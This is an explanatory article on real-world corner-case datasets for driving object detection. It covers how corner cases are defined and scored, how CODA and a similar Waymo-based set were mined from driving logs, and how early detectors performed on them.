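# Real-world corner-case datasets for camera and lidar object detection in driving

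## What counts as a corner case and how detection is scored

An object detector is a program that locates and names objects in sensor data. In a car with driver assistance or self-driving software, it gives the rest of the system a list of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists to plan around. Engineers train detectors on recordings of ordinary traffic in which annotators have marked a short list of classes, and they usually test them on similar recordings. Dogs, lost cargo, strollers and overturned trucks also appear on roads, but the usual tests contain few of them. Researchers have therefore built corner-case datasets, which are collections of real recordings that test detectors on rare objects. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced one with 1,500 camera scenes from existing driving logs, and lidar datasets with the same purpose followed in 2025 and 2026.

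A score on a corner-case dataset depends on which objects its builders count as corner cases and what they require a detector to do to get credit for finding one. Papers differ on both, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable.

### What a detector outputs

A camera detector takes an image and returns rectangles, or 2D boxes, each with a class name and a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to each reflection, producing a point cloud of many thousands of points in space. A lidar detector turns the cloud into 3D boxes, each with a position, length, width, height and heading. Other lidar models give every point a class instead of returning boxes, so a dog would show up as a small clump of points with the same label.

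In all of these cases the names come from a fixed list. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, write the camera version as

M(x, t*) = {b, c}

where x is the image, b the boxes and c the scores for a predefined set of classes. The threshold t* is the confidence below which the system discards a box, and developers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on the trained classes. Nobody tunes it for dogs.

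A closed-set detector can output only the classes in its training labels. SODA10M, the driving-image dataset that CODA uses as its reference, has six classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle. A detector limited to those classes cannot label a dog correctly. It can draw a box around the dog and label it a pedestrian, or it can return no box, and Montoya and colleagues count both outcomes as safety-critical. For a braking decision, a missing box is worse than a wrong label, which may do little harm.

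Training can make a detector more likely to miss objects outside its class list. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) points out that training images already contain many such objects, which the detector learns as background because nobody has labelled them. Even so, the paper notes, earlier tests found detectors assigning unknown objects to a known class, often with very high confidence.

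### Five levels of corner case

An early definition, in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), is "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, kept that wording and sorted examples into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect in theory:

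- Pixel level: the sensor image itself is faulty, for example from dead pixels, a leaf on the windshield or glare at the end of a tunnel.
- Domain level: the whole setting shifts, as when snow covers the city or a car from the continent starts driving on the left in Britain.
- Object level: a single thing appears that the system has not met. Their examples include a bear in a residential street and a person with a walking frame.
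- Scene level: known objects turn up in an unusual place (a fallen tree on the road) or in unusual numbers (a demonstration).
- Scenario level: the difficulty only shows over several frames, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked trailer.

The scheme also applies to lidar. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) describes object-level anomalies as visible in a single point cloud and scenario-level cases as visible only across several. The levels are still in use. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, describes corner cases in much the same terms.

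In this literature, a corner case is a rare object or situation that a perception system is likely to mishandle. It is usually a single object, as in CODA and the other datasets that test detectors on rare objects in the road.

The boundary between levels is not always clear. A dog on the carriageway is a plain object-level case. Breitenstein and colleagues place traffic cones left on the street after an oil spill at scene level, because they treat the cone as a known object in an odd place. In CODA the cone is a novel object, since SODA10M has no such class. An overturned truck is a known kind of object in an unknown pose, which does not fit neatly into either level. Whether an object is "known" depends on the label set, and the levels do not specify one.

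### A definition from the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to definition by example altogether. One of their complaints is that the older scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, while the more automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate exclusively in traffic jams. They propose instead that a new observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if

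P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data D. They then split corner cases in two. In a semantic corner case the label has near-zero probability in training, and so does the local patch of the image that holds the object, while the image as a whole looks ordinary. In a co-variate corner case the labels are familiar and the whole image is not, as with fog or sensor noise.

This definition is useful because it ties the term to a particular detector and its data. It also implies a remedy, since a corner case ceases to be one once developers add the missing kind of example to the training set. One drawback is that the probability of a new image can't be read directly from a finite set of training images. Anyone applying the definition has to estimate a density, which Schmidt and colleagues do from distances between images in a network's internal features. Another is that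 the same object can be a corner case for one detector but not for another. A public benchmark needs a fixed criterion, which is presumably why CODA applies SODA10M's classes to every detector, including those trained on other data.

The two subtypes also fit the three test objects badly. The dog is a semantic corner case if no training image contains one. If the training images contain unlabeled cones, the label "cone" has probability zero but the image patch does not, so the cone doesn't meet the formula for a semantic corner case. The overturned truck doesn't meet it either, because its image patch is rare but the label "truck" is common. Schmidt and colleagues write that unfamiliar variants of known categories are semantic corner cases, but their formula covers these variants only if the labels are fine enough to distinguish an overturned truck from an upright one. All three objects satisfy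 the general definition, P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

The distributional definition also drops the word "relevant", so it counts a dog asleep behind a fence, which is as improbable as a dog in the lane. By contrast, *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving clips, values a clip highly only if the unusual element clearly changes what the vehicle does, for instance by making it brake or wait. CODA is closer to this view, since it required some risk of collision as well as novelty.

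### Rare, unlabelled and unseen

Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. An object can be rare in traffic, absent from the label set, or absent from the training images, and these come apart:

| Object | Rare in traffic? | Outside SODA10M's six classes? | Absent from the training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | No | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Dog on the carriageway | Yes | Yes | Possibly; dogs on leads may appear unlabelled |
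| Overturned truck | Yes | No | Probably |

The entries in the last column are judgements, because nobody has searched the images for dogs. The cone is a surprising entry because it is an everyday object. Traffic facilities such as cones and barriers make up most of the annotated corner cases in CODA, and Li and colleagues explain that they are more common than the rest and often appear in large quantities. A detector may miss cones because its training labels left them out, so more labels would help. Overturned trucks are already covered by a label, but there are too few pictures of them.

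Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for unknown objects in general in *Open-set object detection*. In their "unlabeled" scenario, the unknown objects appear in the training images without annotation; in the "unseen" scenario, they are absent. They consider the unseen scenario more realistic and give the electric scooter as an example. That seems right for scooters, which older recordings cannot contain, but less so for cones. The distinction also matters for scoring, because a detector that has learned to treat unlabelled cones as background starts at a disadvantage on cones but not on scooters.

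### Open-set, open-world and out-of-distribution

A closed-set detector has no output for an object like the dog. An open-set detector must find objects of the trained classes and also mark objects of any other class as "unknown". Open-world detection, as Joseph and colleagues define it, adds a second step. At a given time the detector has C known classes. People look through its unknowns and supply labels for n new classes, which the detector then learns without retraining from scratch or forgetting the old ones. Some authors use "open-world" for the first step alone.

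Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, found that papers use "open-set detection" for two different goals. In some, the detector only has to keep finding cars without mistaking a dog for one. In others, it has to find the dog as well. Hosoya and colleagues argue that the more ambitious goal is ill-posed if "unknown" covers any object, since it is unclear whether a car's tyre, for example, counts as an object. They would limit the unknowns to relatives of the known classes, such as unfamiliar traffic signs for a detector trained on traffic signs. This only partly solves the problem for driving, because lost cargo has no natural parent class. Limiting the unknowns by position, to anything solid in the vehicle's path, seems closer to what a driver needs.

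The terms in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) come from image classification. An ID item belongs to the distribution or the label set on which a model was trained, and an OOD item does not. These two criteria can give different answers. An overturned truck, for example, is ID by label but OOD by appearance, and each benchmark chooses its own definition. OOD detection for boxes is also a narrower task than open-set detection. As Ammar and colleagues describe it, such methods decide which of a detector's existing boxes contain something unknown, so they don't find objects that have no box.

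### Box overlap, recall and precision

To score a detector, evaluation software first has to decide whether a predicted box fits an annotated one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with volume replacing area for 3D boxes. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Boxes match if their IoU reaches a chosen threshold, so this pair matches at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

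Each annotated object can match at most one predicted box. Matched boxes are true positives (TP), the remaining predictions are false positives (FP), and annotated objects without a match are false negatives (FN). From these follow

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Average recall (AR) removes the dependence on one IoU threshold. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) introduced it as recall averaged over IoU from 0.5 to 1, after finding that recall at 0.5 alone was a poor predictor of how well a complete detector would work. The version in common use comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. The copy of its evaluation code in EasyCV, a software toolbox, has ten thresholds:

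AR = (1/10) × [R(0.50) + R(0.55) + … + R(0.95)]

where R(t) is the recall at IoU threshold t. The code also caps the number of boxes per image at 1, 10 or 100. The cap is needed because AR never charges for a wrong box, and a detector can raise it simply by returning more of them.

Average precision (AP) does charge for wrong boxes. The software ranks all predictions by confidence and goes down the list, noting recall and precision after each box. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

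AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

where p(r) is the best precision available at recall r or higher. The COCO code approximates the integral at 101 recall levels, and the usual headline figure is an average over the ten IoU thresholds and all classes.

### One image, scored twice

Suppose an image contains four rare objects (an overturned truck, a dog and two traffic cones) along with some ordinary cars and a pedestrian. As in CODA, the annotators have marked only the rare objects. A closed-set detector with the SODA10M classes returns ten boxes.

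| Confidence | What the box covers | Class given | IoU with an annotated object | Result at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Car ahead | car | none | false positive |
| 0.96 | Car in the next lane | car | none | false positive |
| 0.93 | Parked car | car | none | false positive |
| 0.90 | Overturned truck | truck | 0.82 | true positive |
| 0.81 | Pedestrian on the pavement | pedestrian | none | false positive |
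| 0.64 | Dog | pedestrian | 0.67 | true positive |
| 0.52 | Distant car | car | none | false positive |
| 0.40 | First cone | pedestrian | 0.58 | true positive |
| 0.22 | Overturned truck again | truck | 0.55 | false positive |
| 0.11 | Shadow | car | none | false positive |

No box covers the second cone, so recall at IoU 0.5 is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 3/10, or 30%. For AR, the truck box passes seven of the ten thresholds, the dog box four and the cone box two, which gives (7 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 40 = 32.5%. AP at IoU 0.5 is about 28%.

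Five of the seven false positives are correct detections of ordinary road users that nobody annotated. If the annotators had boxed those five too, the same output would have a recall of 8/9 and a precision of 8/10. Li and colleagues say they use AR on CODA because only some of the objects in a scene are annotated, so a detector that found everything would get a low AP.

But AR does not penalize false detections. If we add ninety random boxes to the list and one lands on the second cone, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 4%. A car with that detector would keep braking for objects that aren't there. A detector that returned only the truck would have perfect precision but a recall of 25%. On a partly annotated dataset, recall measures only whether the object was among the predicted boxes.

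The dog also counts as found in the table, although the detector called it a pedestrian, because class-agnostic scoring requires only a fitting box. If the class also had to be correct, only the truck would count and recall would drop from 75% to 25%. An open-set test could be harsher still. Ammar and colleagues observe that a detector that boxes every unknown object but assigns each one a known class gets an AP of zero for unknowns. AR also includes the cone, which was detected with a confidence of 0.40, but a vehicle whose software discards detections below 0.5 would not react to it.

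### AUROC and FPR95

OOD methods give each predicted box an anomaly score s, which should be high for unknown objects. Two figures, both borrowed from image classification, summarise how well the score separates OOD items from ID items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item:

AUROC = P(s_OOD > s_ID)

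with ties counted as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, fixes an operating point. Choose the threshold τ that catches 95% of the OOD items, then count the ID items that it wrongly flags:

FPR95 = P(s_ID ≥ τ), with τ such that P(s_OOD ≥ τ) = 0.95

This example uses eight boxes from the image above, three on rare objects (counting the truck as OOD) and five on ordinary road users. If every rare object scores higher than every ordinary one, except that the parked car scores higher than the cone, then 14 of the 15 possible rare-ordinary pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.93. Catching at least 95% of three rare objects means catching all three. A threshold low enough to do that also flags the parked car, one of the five ordinary boxes, so FPR95 is 20%.

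Some papers, including *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, treat ID as the positive class instead. This does not change AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of OOD items that pass as normal when the threshold keeps 95% of the ID items. On the same eight boxes, one of the three OOD boxes passes, so FPR95 is 33%. Readers comparing FPR95 across papers need to check which convention each paper uses.

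The second cone doesn't affect any of these numbers, because it has no box and therefore no score. AUROC would still be 0.93 if the detector had missed ten cones. Montoya and colleagues mainly object to using the two figures for object detection because a good value looks like evidence that the system finds unknown objects, when it only concerns the boxes the system has already drawn.

### Four ways of obtaining rare objects

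Every score above needs rare objects with annotations, and builders of datasets get them in four ways:

- A log-mined dataset, such as CODA, takes its rare objects from recordings of ordinary driving.
- A withheld-class benchmark leaves some labelled classes out of the training labels and uses them as the unknowns, as BDD-Anomaly does with the trains and motorcycles of the driving dataset BDD100K.
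- A staged dataset contains objects that people put on a real road and recorded with real sensors, as in Lost and Found (2016), which has small obstacles.
- A cross-dataset benchmark takes one image collection as ID and a different one as OOD, for instance BDD100K for training and photographs from COCO as the source of unknowns.

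## How CODA was selected from driving logs

Ordinary driving contains few corner cases, so building a dataset of them from driving logs requires a search. To build CODA, Li and colleagues searched more than a million recorded scenes and kept 1,500. A scene is one camera image and the lidar scan from the same moment. The search method matters for every later score on CODA, because the dataset can only contain objects that the search could find.

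### Two criteria and three sources

An object counts as a corner case in CODA if it meets both of these criteria:

- Risk: the object blocks, or is about to block, a potential path of the vehicle that carries the camera. Trees, buildings and other static things off the road don't count.
- Novelty: the object belongs to none of SODA10M's six classes, or it is an unusual instance of one of them.

The annotators marked 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, about four per scene. Li and colleagues list buses, mopeds, strollers, wheelchairs, suitcases and phone booths among the classes, and the only animal is the dog. Five of the 34 are also SODA10M classes (CODA has no trams), and over 90% of the objects belong to the other 29. Most of the objects are cones and other traffic facilities, while some classes have only a handful of objects, so an overall score on CODA depends heavily on cones and hardly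 at all on rare classes such as dogs.

The scenes come from three public datasets with camera and lidar recordings:

| Source | Recorded in | Scenes | Corner cases | Per scene | Classes | Most frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | Several Chinese cities | 1,057 | 4,413 | 4.2 | 32 | Traffic cone, bollard, barrier, traffic sign |
| KITTI | A mid-size German city | 309 | 399 | 1.3 | 6 | Trailer, recreational vehicle, motorcycle, bus |
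| nuScenes | Singapore | 134 | 1,125 | 8.4 | 17 | Traffic cone, barrier, traffic sign, dustbin |

The scenes from CODA's three source datasets differ so much that they are almost three separate tests. A typical KITTI scene has a single trailer or camper van, while a typical nuScenes scene has a row of cones or barriers. Conditions are mild in all three datasets. Of the scenes, 75% have clear weather, 4% have rain and 9% are at night.

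The annotators seem to have applied the risk criterion loosely, counting many objects as "about to block a potential path" that the car would simply have driven past. In *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) overlaid all the annotated boxes in each dataset and found that most of those in these three parts of CODA sit at the side of the road, with little relation to the vehicle's path. The class list also suggests a loose reading, since it includes phone booths and sentry boxes.

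### Why only ONCE needed a search pipeline

Li and colleagues started from existing labels for KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI's annotators had put odd objects into a "misc" category, and the CODA team went through all of it by hand. nuScenes has boxes for 23 classes in about 40,000 labelled frames, according to *CrossLiDAR* (2026), and the team looked through the uncommon classes.

Only about 15,000 of ONCE's million lidar scans have labels, as *SPOT* (2023) reports, and *CG-SSD* (2022) lists just five labelled classes: car, bus, truck, pedestrian and cyclist. Li and colleagues therefore could not rely on existing labels to find corner cases. They built a pipeline called COPG, for corner-case proposal generation, which takes an unlabelled image and lidar scan and returns boxes around possible corner cases. It needs no labels for the driving logs, although two of its steps use models trained on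 labels made by others.

### COPG step by step

COPG removes the ground because most lidar points lie on the road and would connect every object to its neighbours. It finds the ground with RANSAC (random sample consensus), which fits a plane to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points lie close to it, and repeats this many times. RANSAC selects the plane with the most points close to it, and COPG deletes everything at that plane's level. Li and colleagues also intended this step to remove tin cans and small branches.

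**Clustering.** COPG groups the remaining points into objects using an algorithm designed to run on a moving robot, from *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation* (Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, 2016). The algorithm works on a range image, a grid whose pixels each hold the distance measured by one laser beam. Starting from one pixel, it checks the four neighbours, adds those that seem to lie on the same object, and continues outwards from them.

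The check uses an angle. Suppose two neighbouring beams, separated by an angle α, measure a longer distance d₁ and a shorter distance d₂. Let θ be the angle at the farther point between its beam and the line joining the two points. Then

tan θ = d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α)

If both beams hit the back of a car, d₁ and d₂ are nearly equal and θ is close to 90°. If one beam hits the car and the other hits a wall far behind it, θ is small. COPG puts two points in the same object when θ exceeds 8°.

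If two beams are 0.4° apart and the nearer point is 20 metres away, a 5-metre jump in depth gives θ ≈ 1.6°, so the rule assigns the points to different objects. A half-metre jump gives θ ≈ 16°, so they stay together. The threshold is a jump of about 1 metre at a distance of 20 metres, and about 2.5 metres at 50 metres. A child standing half a metre in front of a parked van could therefore end up in the van's cluster.

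COPG projects each cluster onto the camera image and draws a 2D box around it, leaving out clusters that are too far away or have too few points. The distance limit in the final settings is 50, presumably in metres.

**Background removal.** Many of these boxes contain hedges or house fronts. To help remove them, COPG uses DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model that assigns a class to every pixel. The model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street images with 19 classes. COPG treats nine of these as background: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, vegetation, terrain and sky. It drops a box if background pixels cover more than 45% of it.

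The next step removes candidate boxes that contain ordinary road users. To find these road users, Li and colleagues used a strong detector, Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages. They trained it on a private dataset of millions of scenes similar to ONCE, and discarded any candidate box that overlapped one of its detections with an IoU above 0.25. They chose not to use human labels for this step, even where labels existed, because an overturned truck would be labelled "truck" and removed, whereas a detector that fails to recognise it leaves it in the pool.

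COPG left about 10% of ONCE's scenes, or roughly 100,000. People then removed every scene without a valid corner case, leaving 1,057. CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, gave each object a provisional class. Annotators corrected the classes, tightened the boxes and added corner cases that the pipeline had missed in the selected scenes. Two other annotators verified each annotator's work. Objects that nobody could identify or easily categorise went into a "misc" class.

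Li and colleagues cite the 1,057 scenes, about 0.1% of ONCE, as evidence that corner cases are rare in real-world data. Corner cases surely are rare, but this figure is weak evidence because it omits any that COPG discarded by mistake. It also counts images, and *ONCE-3DLanes* (2022), which uses the same recordings, reports that the camera took two images per second and that most adjacent images are very similar. One cone could therefore account for many scenes, unless the reviewers removed near-duplicates. In KITTI, where the team started from labels, the 309 scenes are 4% of the 7,481 training images. This roughly fortyfold difference probably has more to do with how the scenes were selected than with differences between German and Chinese roads.

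### How well COPG finds corner cases

Li and colleagues tested how much each setting matters by changing one at a time and rerunning COPG on the 1,057 selected ONCE scenes. They scored its boxes against the 4,413 final annotations. The first row below shows the settings they adopted, and each later row changes one of them.

| Setting | Proposed boxes | Scenes with a proposal | AP (%) | AR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
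| Adopted settings | 1,522 | 1,040 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Angle threshold 4° instead of 8° | 1,039 | 763 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Angle threshold 16° | 1,652 | 965 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Distance limit 25 instead of 50 | 1,336 | 935 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Distance limit 100 | 1,548 | 1,040 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Background up to 15% of a box instead of 45% | 412 | 308 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Background up to 75% of a box | 2,315 | 1,056 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
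| Overlap with a common object up to 0 instead of 0.25 | 834 | 643 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Overlap with a common object up to 0.50 | 1,660 | 1,041 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

With the adopted settings, COPG proposes about one box for every three corner cases, so it would miss about two thirds of the objects even if every box were perfect. Its AR of 5.1% means that only about 225 of the 4,413 annotations have a matching box, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. However, 1,040 of the 1,057 scenes contain at least one proposal, so COPG was useful for finding scenes, while people supplied most of the boxes.

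The background threshold has the largest effect, and setting it at 45% may explain some of the missing boxes. A cone is roughly triangular, so it fills only about half of its box. If the segmentation model correctly labels the other half as road, the box already exceeds the limit. Raising the limit to 75% adds almost 800 proposals and raises AR to its highest value, 6.1%, although AP falls slightly because more of the boxes are wrong. On the full million scenes, a looser limit would also have given the reviewers more proposals to check, a trade-off that Li and colleagues describe.

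The scene count of 1,040 can't be read as the share of ONCE's corner cases that COPG finds. The test covers only scenes that are in the dataset because COPG flagged them in the first place. To learn what it overlooked, someone would have to search a random sample of the 900,000 discarded scenes, and Li and colleagues report no such check. (It is also a little odd that 17 scenes have no proposal at all under the adopted settings. Perhaps the original run used slightly different ones.)

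The KITTI part of CODA gives a fairer test of COPG, because COPG had no role in choosing its scenes. Li and colleagues treated COPG as if it were a detector and compared it on these scenes with three camera-based methods. Faster R-CNN is an ordinary closed-set detector. The memory-based OOD method compares the features of each candidate box with a stored bank of common objects and backgrounds. Synthesize then Compare regenerates the image from a segmentation map and looks for boxes where the generated and real images differ.

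| Objects and IoU threshold | COPG | Faster R-CNN | Synthesize then Compare | Memory-based OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 0.5 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 17.7 | 21.8 |
| Large, 0.3 | 63.9 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 39.5 |
| Medium, 0.5 | 23.8 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Medium, 0.3 | 39.6 | 26.4 | 12.3 | 6.6 |

The figures are recall in percent. COPG is clearly ahead, as one might expect, since it is the only method that uses lidar and a detector trained on millions of private scenes. Li and colleagues call it "much more comparable to human than the baselines". That description is generous, because COPG misses more than half of the large objects at an IoU of 0.5.

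Much of the gap between 44.9% on KITTI and 5.1% on ONCE comes from the scoring. The ONCE figure averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, and boxes projected from lidar rarely fit that tightly. Even on KITTI, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises recall on large objects by 19 points. KITTI's corner cases are also easier, since they are mostly big vehicles, none count as small in the image, and there is usually one per scene. KITTI's lidar also has 64 beams to ONCE's 40 (*SPOT*), so each object gets more points.

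### What this kind of search misses

Several kinds of object are likely to drop out of such a pipeline, and they include some that matter for safety.

Low, flat objects, such as planks and strips of tyre tread, are the most likely to be lost because they lie at ground level and RANSAC removes them along with the road. Small objects can be lost even when they stand upright. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, which introduces a lidar dataset of objects placed on roads, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) observe that ground-removal methods are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

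COPG is more likely to miss small objects when they are far away. The lidar on the nuScenes cars spreads 32 beams over 40 degrees of height. If evenly spaced, the beams would be about 1.1 metres apart at a range of 50 metres, so a dog could stand between two of them. ONCE's 40-beam sensor may do somewhat better, but a distant dog will still return few points, and COPG discards small clusters and everything beyond its distance limit. Doubling that limit in the ablation added almost nothing, but the test used only scenes that COPG had selected with some distance limit in place, so it is weak evidence about distant objects elsewhere in the logs.

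Background removal has a different weakness. The segmentation model is itself closed-set, so it must label every pixel with one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, none of which covers a concrete block or a fallen branch. If it labels such an object "wall" or "vegetation", COPG drops the object, and CODA loses a corner case to the kind of recognition failure it was built to expose.

The last automatic step removes objects that the private detector boxed but misclassified. For example, it removes a dog labelled as a pedestrian if the box fitted reasonably well. This skews the remaining sample towards objects that the detector, a good one, failed to box at all, which makes the ONCE part of CODA harder than a random sample of rare objects would be. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues find that every detector they tested scores lower on the ONCE part than on CODA as a whole.

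Annotators labeled some of the objects that COPG missed, but only in scenes that contained another valid corner case. For example, a missed dog got a box if it was walking past a cone that COPG had found, but stayed in the discarded 90% if the road was otherwise empty.

### A second pipeline, with a stricter test for the road

*A Multi-modal Data Mining Algorithm for Corner Case* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a corner case mining pipeline (CCMP) that closely resembles COPG, the method used for CODA, and applies it to the large dataset published by the self-driving company Waymo. Both methods combine lidar clustering with a detector that removes familiar objects. They differ mainly in how they identify obstacles. COPG takes all clusters and subtracts the background, while CCMP first determines where the vehicle could drive and keeps only what stands in that area.

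CCMP marks the drivable area in the camera image with a segmentation model and selects the lidar points that fall inside it. RANSAC fits a plane to these points over 500 rounds, starting from 15 points each time, and treats everything within 30 centimetres of the plane as road. CCMP then builds a polygon of the road surface, keeps the points above it and groups them with DBSCAN, which joins points that lie close together. DBSCAN needs at least 35 points within a distance of 1.5 to start a group. A Cascade R-CNN trained on driving datasets such as BDD100K removes the common objects, and people check the rest.

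This should yield fewer roadside objects than COPG, which would address Bogdoll and colleagues' complaint. It still has a blind spot for distant objects and for those less than 30 centimetres high. Wang and colleagues chose that margin deliberately because they judged that branches and bottles hardly affect safety, but it also excludes bricks.

CCMP produced 3,257 images, which manual work reduced to a set of 3,200 called Waymo-Anomaly. Wang and colleagues claim a recall of 91.7% for the pipeline on this set. Since the set came from the pipeline, the figure can't account for corner cases that CCMP missed in the rest of Waymo's recordings. The set is also private, so nobody outside the team can check the figure. Novel classes make up only 0.4% of the objects in Waymo-Anomaly, compared with more than 90% in CODA. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Waymo-Anomaly also includes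 boxes for ordinary cars and pedestrians and counts familiar objects in glare or darkness as corner cases.

### Can a traffic cone be novel?

A more basic objection from Nekrasov and colleagues is that CODA's cones and barriers may well appear in the training data. They define an anomaly as a dangerous object that is absent from that data. They consider the overlap acceptable for an open-set test but contrary to anomaly segmentation, where a model has to pick out objects that were not in its training data.

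Novelty in CODA is relative to a list of labels, and Li and colleagues never claimed that their objects were unseen. They say they took SODA10M's list "for simplicity". A different list would give different corner cases. Buses, for example, count as novel in CODA because SODA10M has no bus class, although ONCE's own annotators routinely labelled them. Bogdoll and colleagues found that most other anomaly datasets treat the 19 Cityscapes classes as normal. Those classes include buses, motorcycles and traffic signs, all of which are novel in CODA.

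The objection and the answer are both correct, because one concerns unseen objects and the other unlabelled ones. A detector may miss CODA's cones only because it lacked labels for them, but that failure is still worth knowing about before the detector is used near roadworks. Cones and barriers make up most of the total, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well a detector finds objects that no training image contained.

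Every box has a class name, so a tester could leave out the cones and barriers and keep the dogs, wheelchairs and suitcases. That would be closer to what Nekrasov and colleagues want, but the sample would be small, and someone would still have to check that the training images contained no dogs.

### CODA2022

While the paper was under review, Li and colleagues extended the dataset by 8,711 scenes with more than 28,000 new corner cases. The extended version, CODA2022, was the test set for a competition at the SSLAD workshop of ECCV 2022, a computer-vision conference. According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, it has 9,768 images from SODA10M and ONCE, including the 1,057 ONCE images of the original set, which is consistent with 8,711 added scenes. It excludes the 443 scenes from KITTI and nuScenes. Including them would give 10,211, presumably the basis for the figure of about 10,000 on the project's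 website, CODA (2021).

CODA2022 has 80,180 annotated objects in 43 categories. The seven common categories are the six from SODA10M and the bus, which was not classed as common in the earlier version of the dataset. The images are split into validation and test sets of 4,884 each. The validation set covers 29 of the categories and the test set covers all 43, so a system tuned on the validation set is tested on 14 additional categories. The test annotations were not published until February 2024.

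Bogdoll and colleagues counted 4,167 images from SODA10M and 717 from ONCE in the validation half. This conflicts with a note on the CODA download page, according to which the validation half also contains the original set's 1,057 ONCE images, since at most 717 of them can be there. If the *Data Usage* page is right that all 1,057 are somewhere in CODA2022, at least 340 must be in the test half.

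SODA10M, which supplies 85% of the images in the validation half, has no lidar, so COPG could not have processed those images. The team instead used FILIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, for a first round of labels and then worked by hand. This gave objects that lidar clustering would miss a better chance of being found, though no ablation of this procedure has been published. Bogdoll and colleagues found more corner cases near the centre of the SODA10M images, which they attributed to that dataset being crowdsourced.

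According to SSLAD's *Challenges* page, annotators labelled every object of the common categories in CODA2022, not only the corner cases, so that the competition could use average precision alongside recall. For novel categories, they still labelled only objects that obstruct or might obstruct the road. A detector therefore loses precision when it correctly boxes an unlabelled cone on the pavement.

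The competition rules allowed training on SODA10M and ONCE, the datasets the test images come from. Both consist mostly of unlabelled images, which many teams use for pre-training. Unless the organisers removed the test images, a competing model could have been trained on them without their labels before the test.

A score "on CODA" may refer to the original 1,500 scenes or to either half of CODA2022, and these differ in sources, classes and annotation rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduced CODA-LM, which adds text descriptions and questions to CODA2022 images. The University of Texas at Austin's Campus Object Dataset (CODa) is an unrelated set of camera and lidar recordings from a robot on a university campus.

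## How much accuracy detectors lose on CODA, and what the figures mean

In 2022 Li and colleagues ran detectors trained on ordinary driving datasets on the 1,500 scenes of the original CODA, without adaptation. The best one reached an average recall (AR) of 12.8%, which is now a historical baseline for detectors of that period. The novelty of the objects is only one of several causes of the low score.

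Li and colleagues tested six closed-set detectors, each in three versions, trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or the Waymo dataset. One of the six, RetinaNet, predicts boxes in a single step at a dense grid of positions across the image. Another, Cascade R-CNN, first uses a region proposal network (RPN) to mark areas that probably contain an object of some kind, then classifies these areas and tightens the boxes in later stages. They also tested RPNs on their own and ORE, the open-world detector that Joseph and colleagues introduced a year earlier.

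### Four scorings

Each detector has up to four scores:

- ORIGIN is the score on ordinary test scenes from the detector's own training dataset.
- CORNER covers all 5,937 annotated corner cases and ignores class names.
- COMMON covers only objects of SODA10M's classes, which are less than 10% of the total. The class has to be right, although all vehicles count as one class.
- NOVEL covers the remaining objects. Only boxes with a label outside the common classes can match them, but the label doesn't have to be the correct one.

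A closed-set detector trained on SODA10M has no labels outside the common classes, so it gets no NOVEL score. BDD100K also labels buses, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs, and boxes with those labels count towards NOVEL. Waymo's annotators used a single class for every kind of vehicle, so Li and colleagues count its vehicle boxes under both COMMON and NOVEL. They concede that this may favour the Waymo detectors.

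| Detector | Trained on | ORIGIN | CORNER | COMMON | NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | – |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
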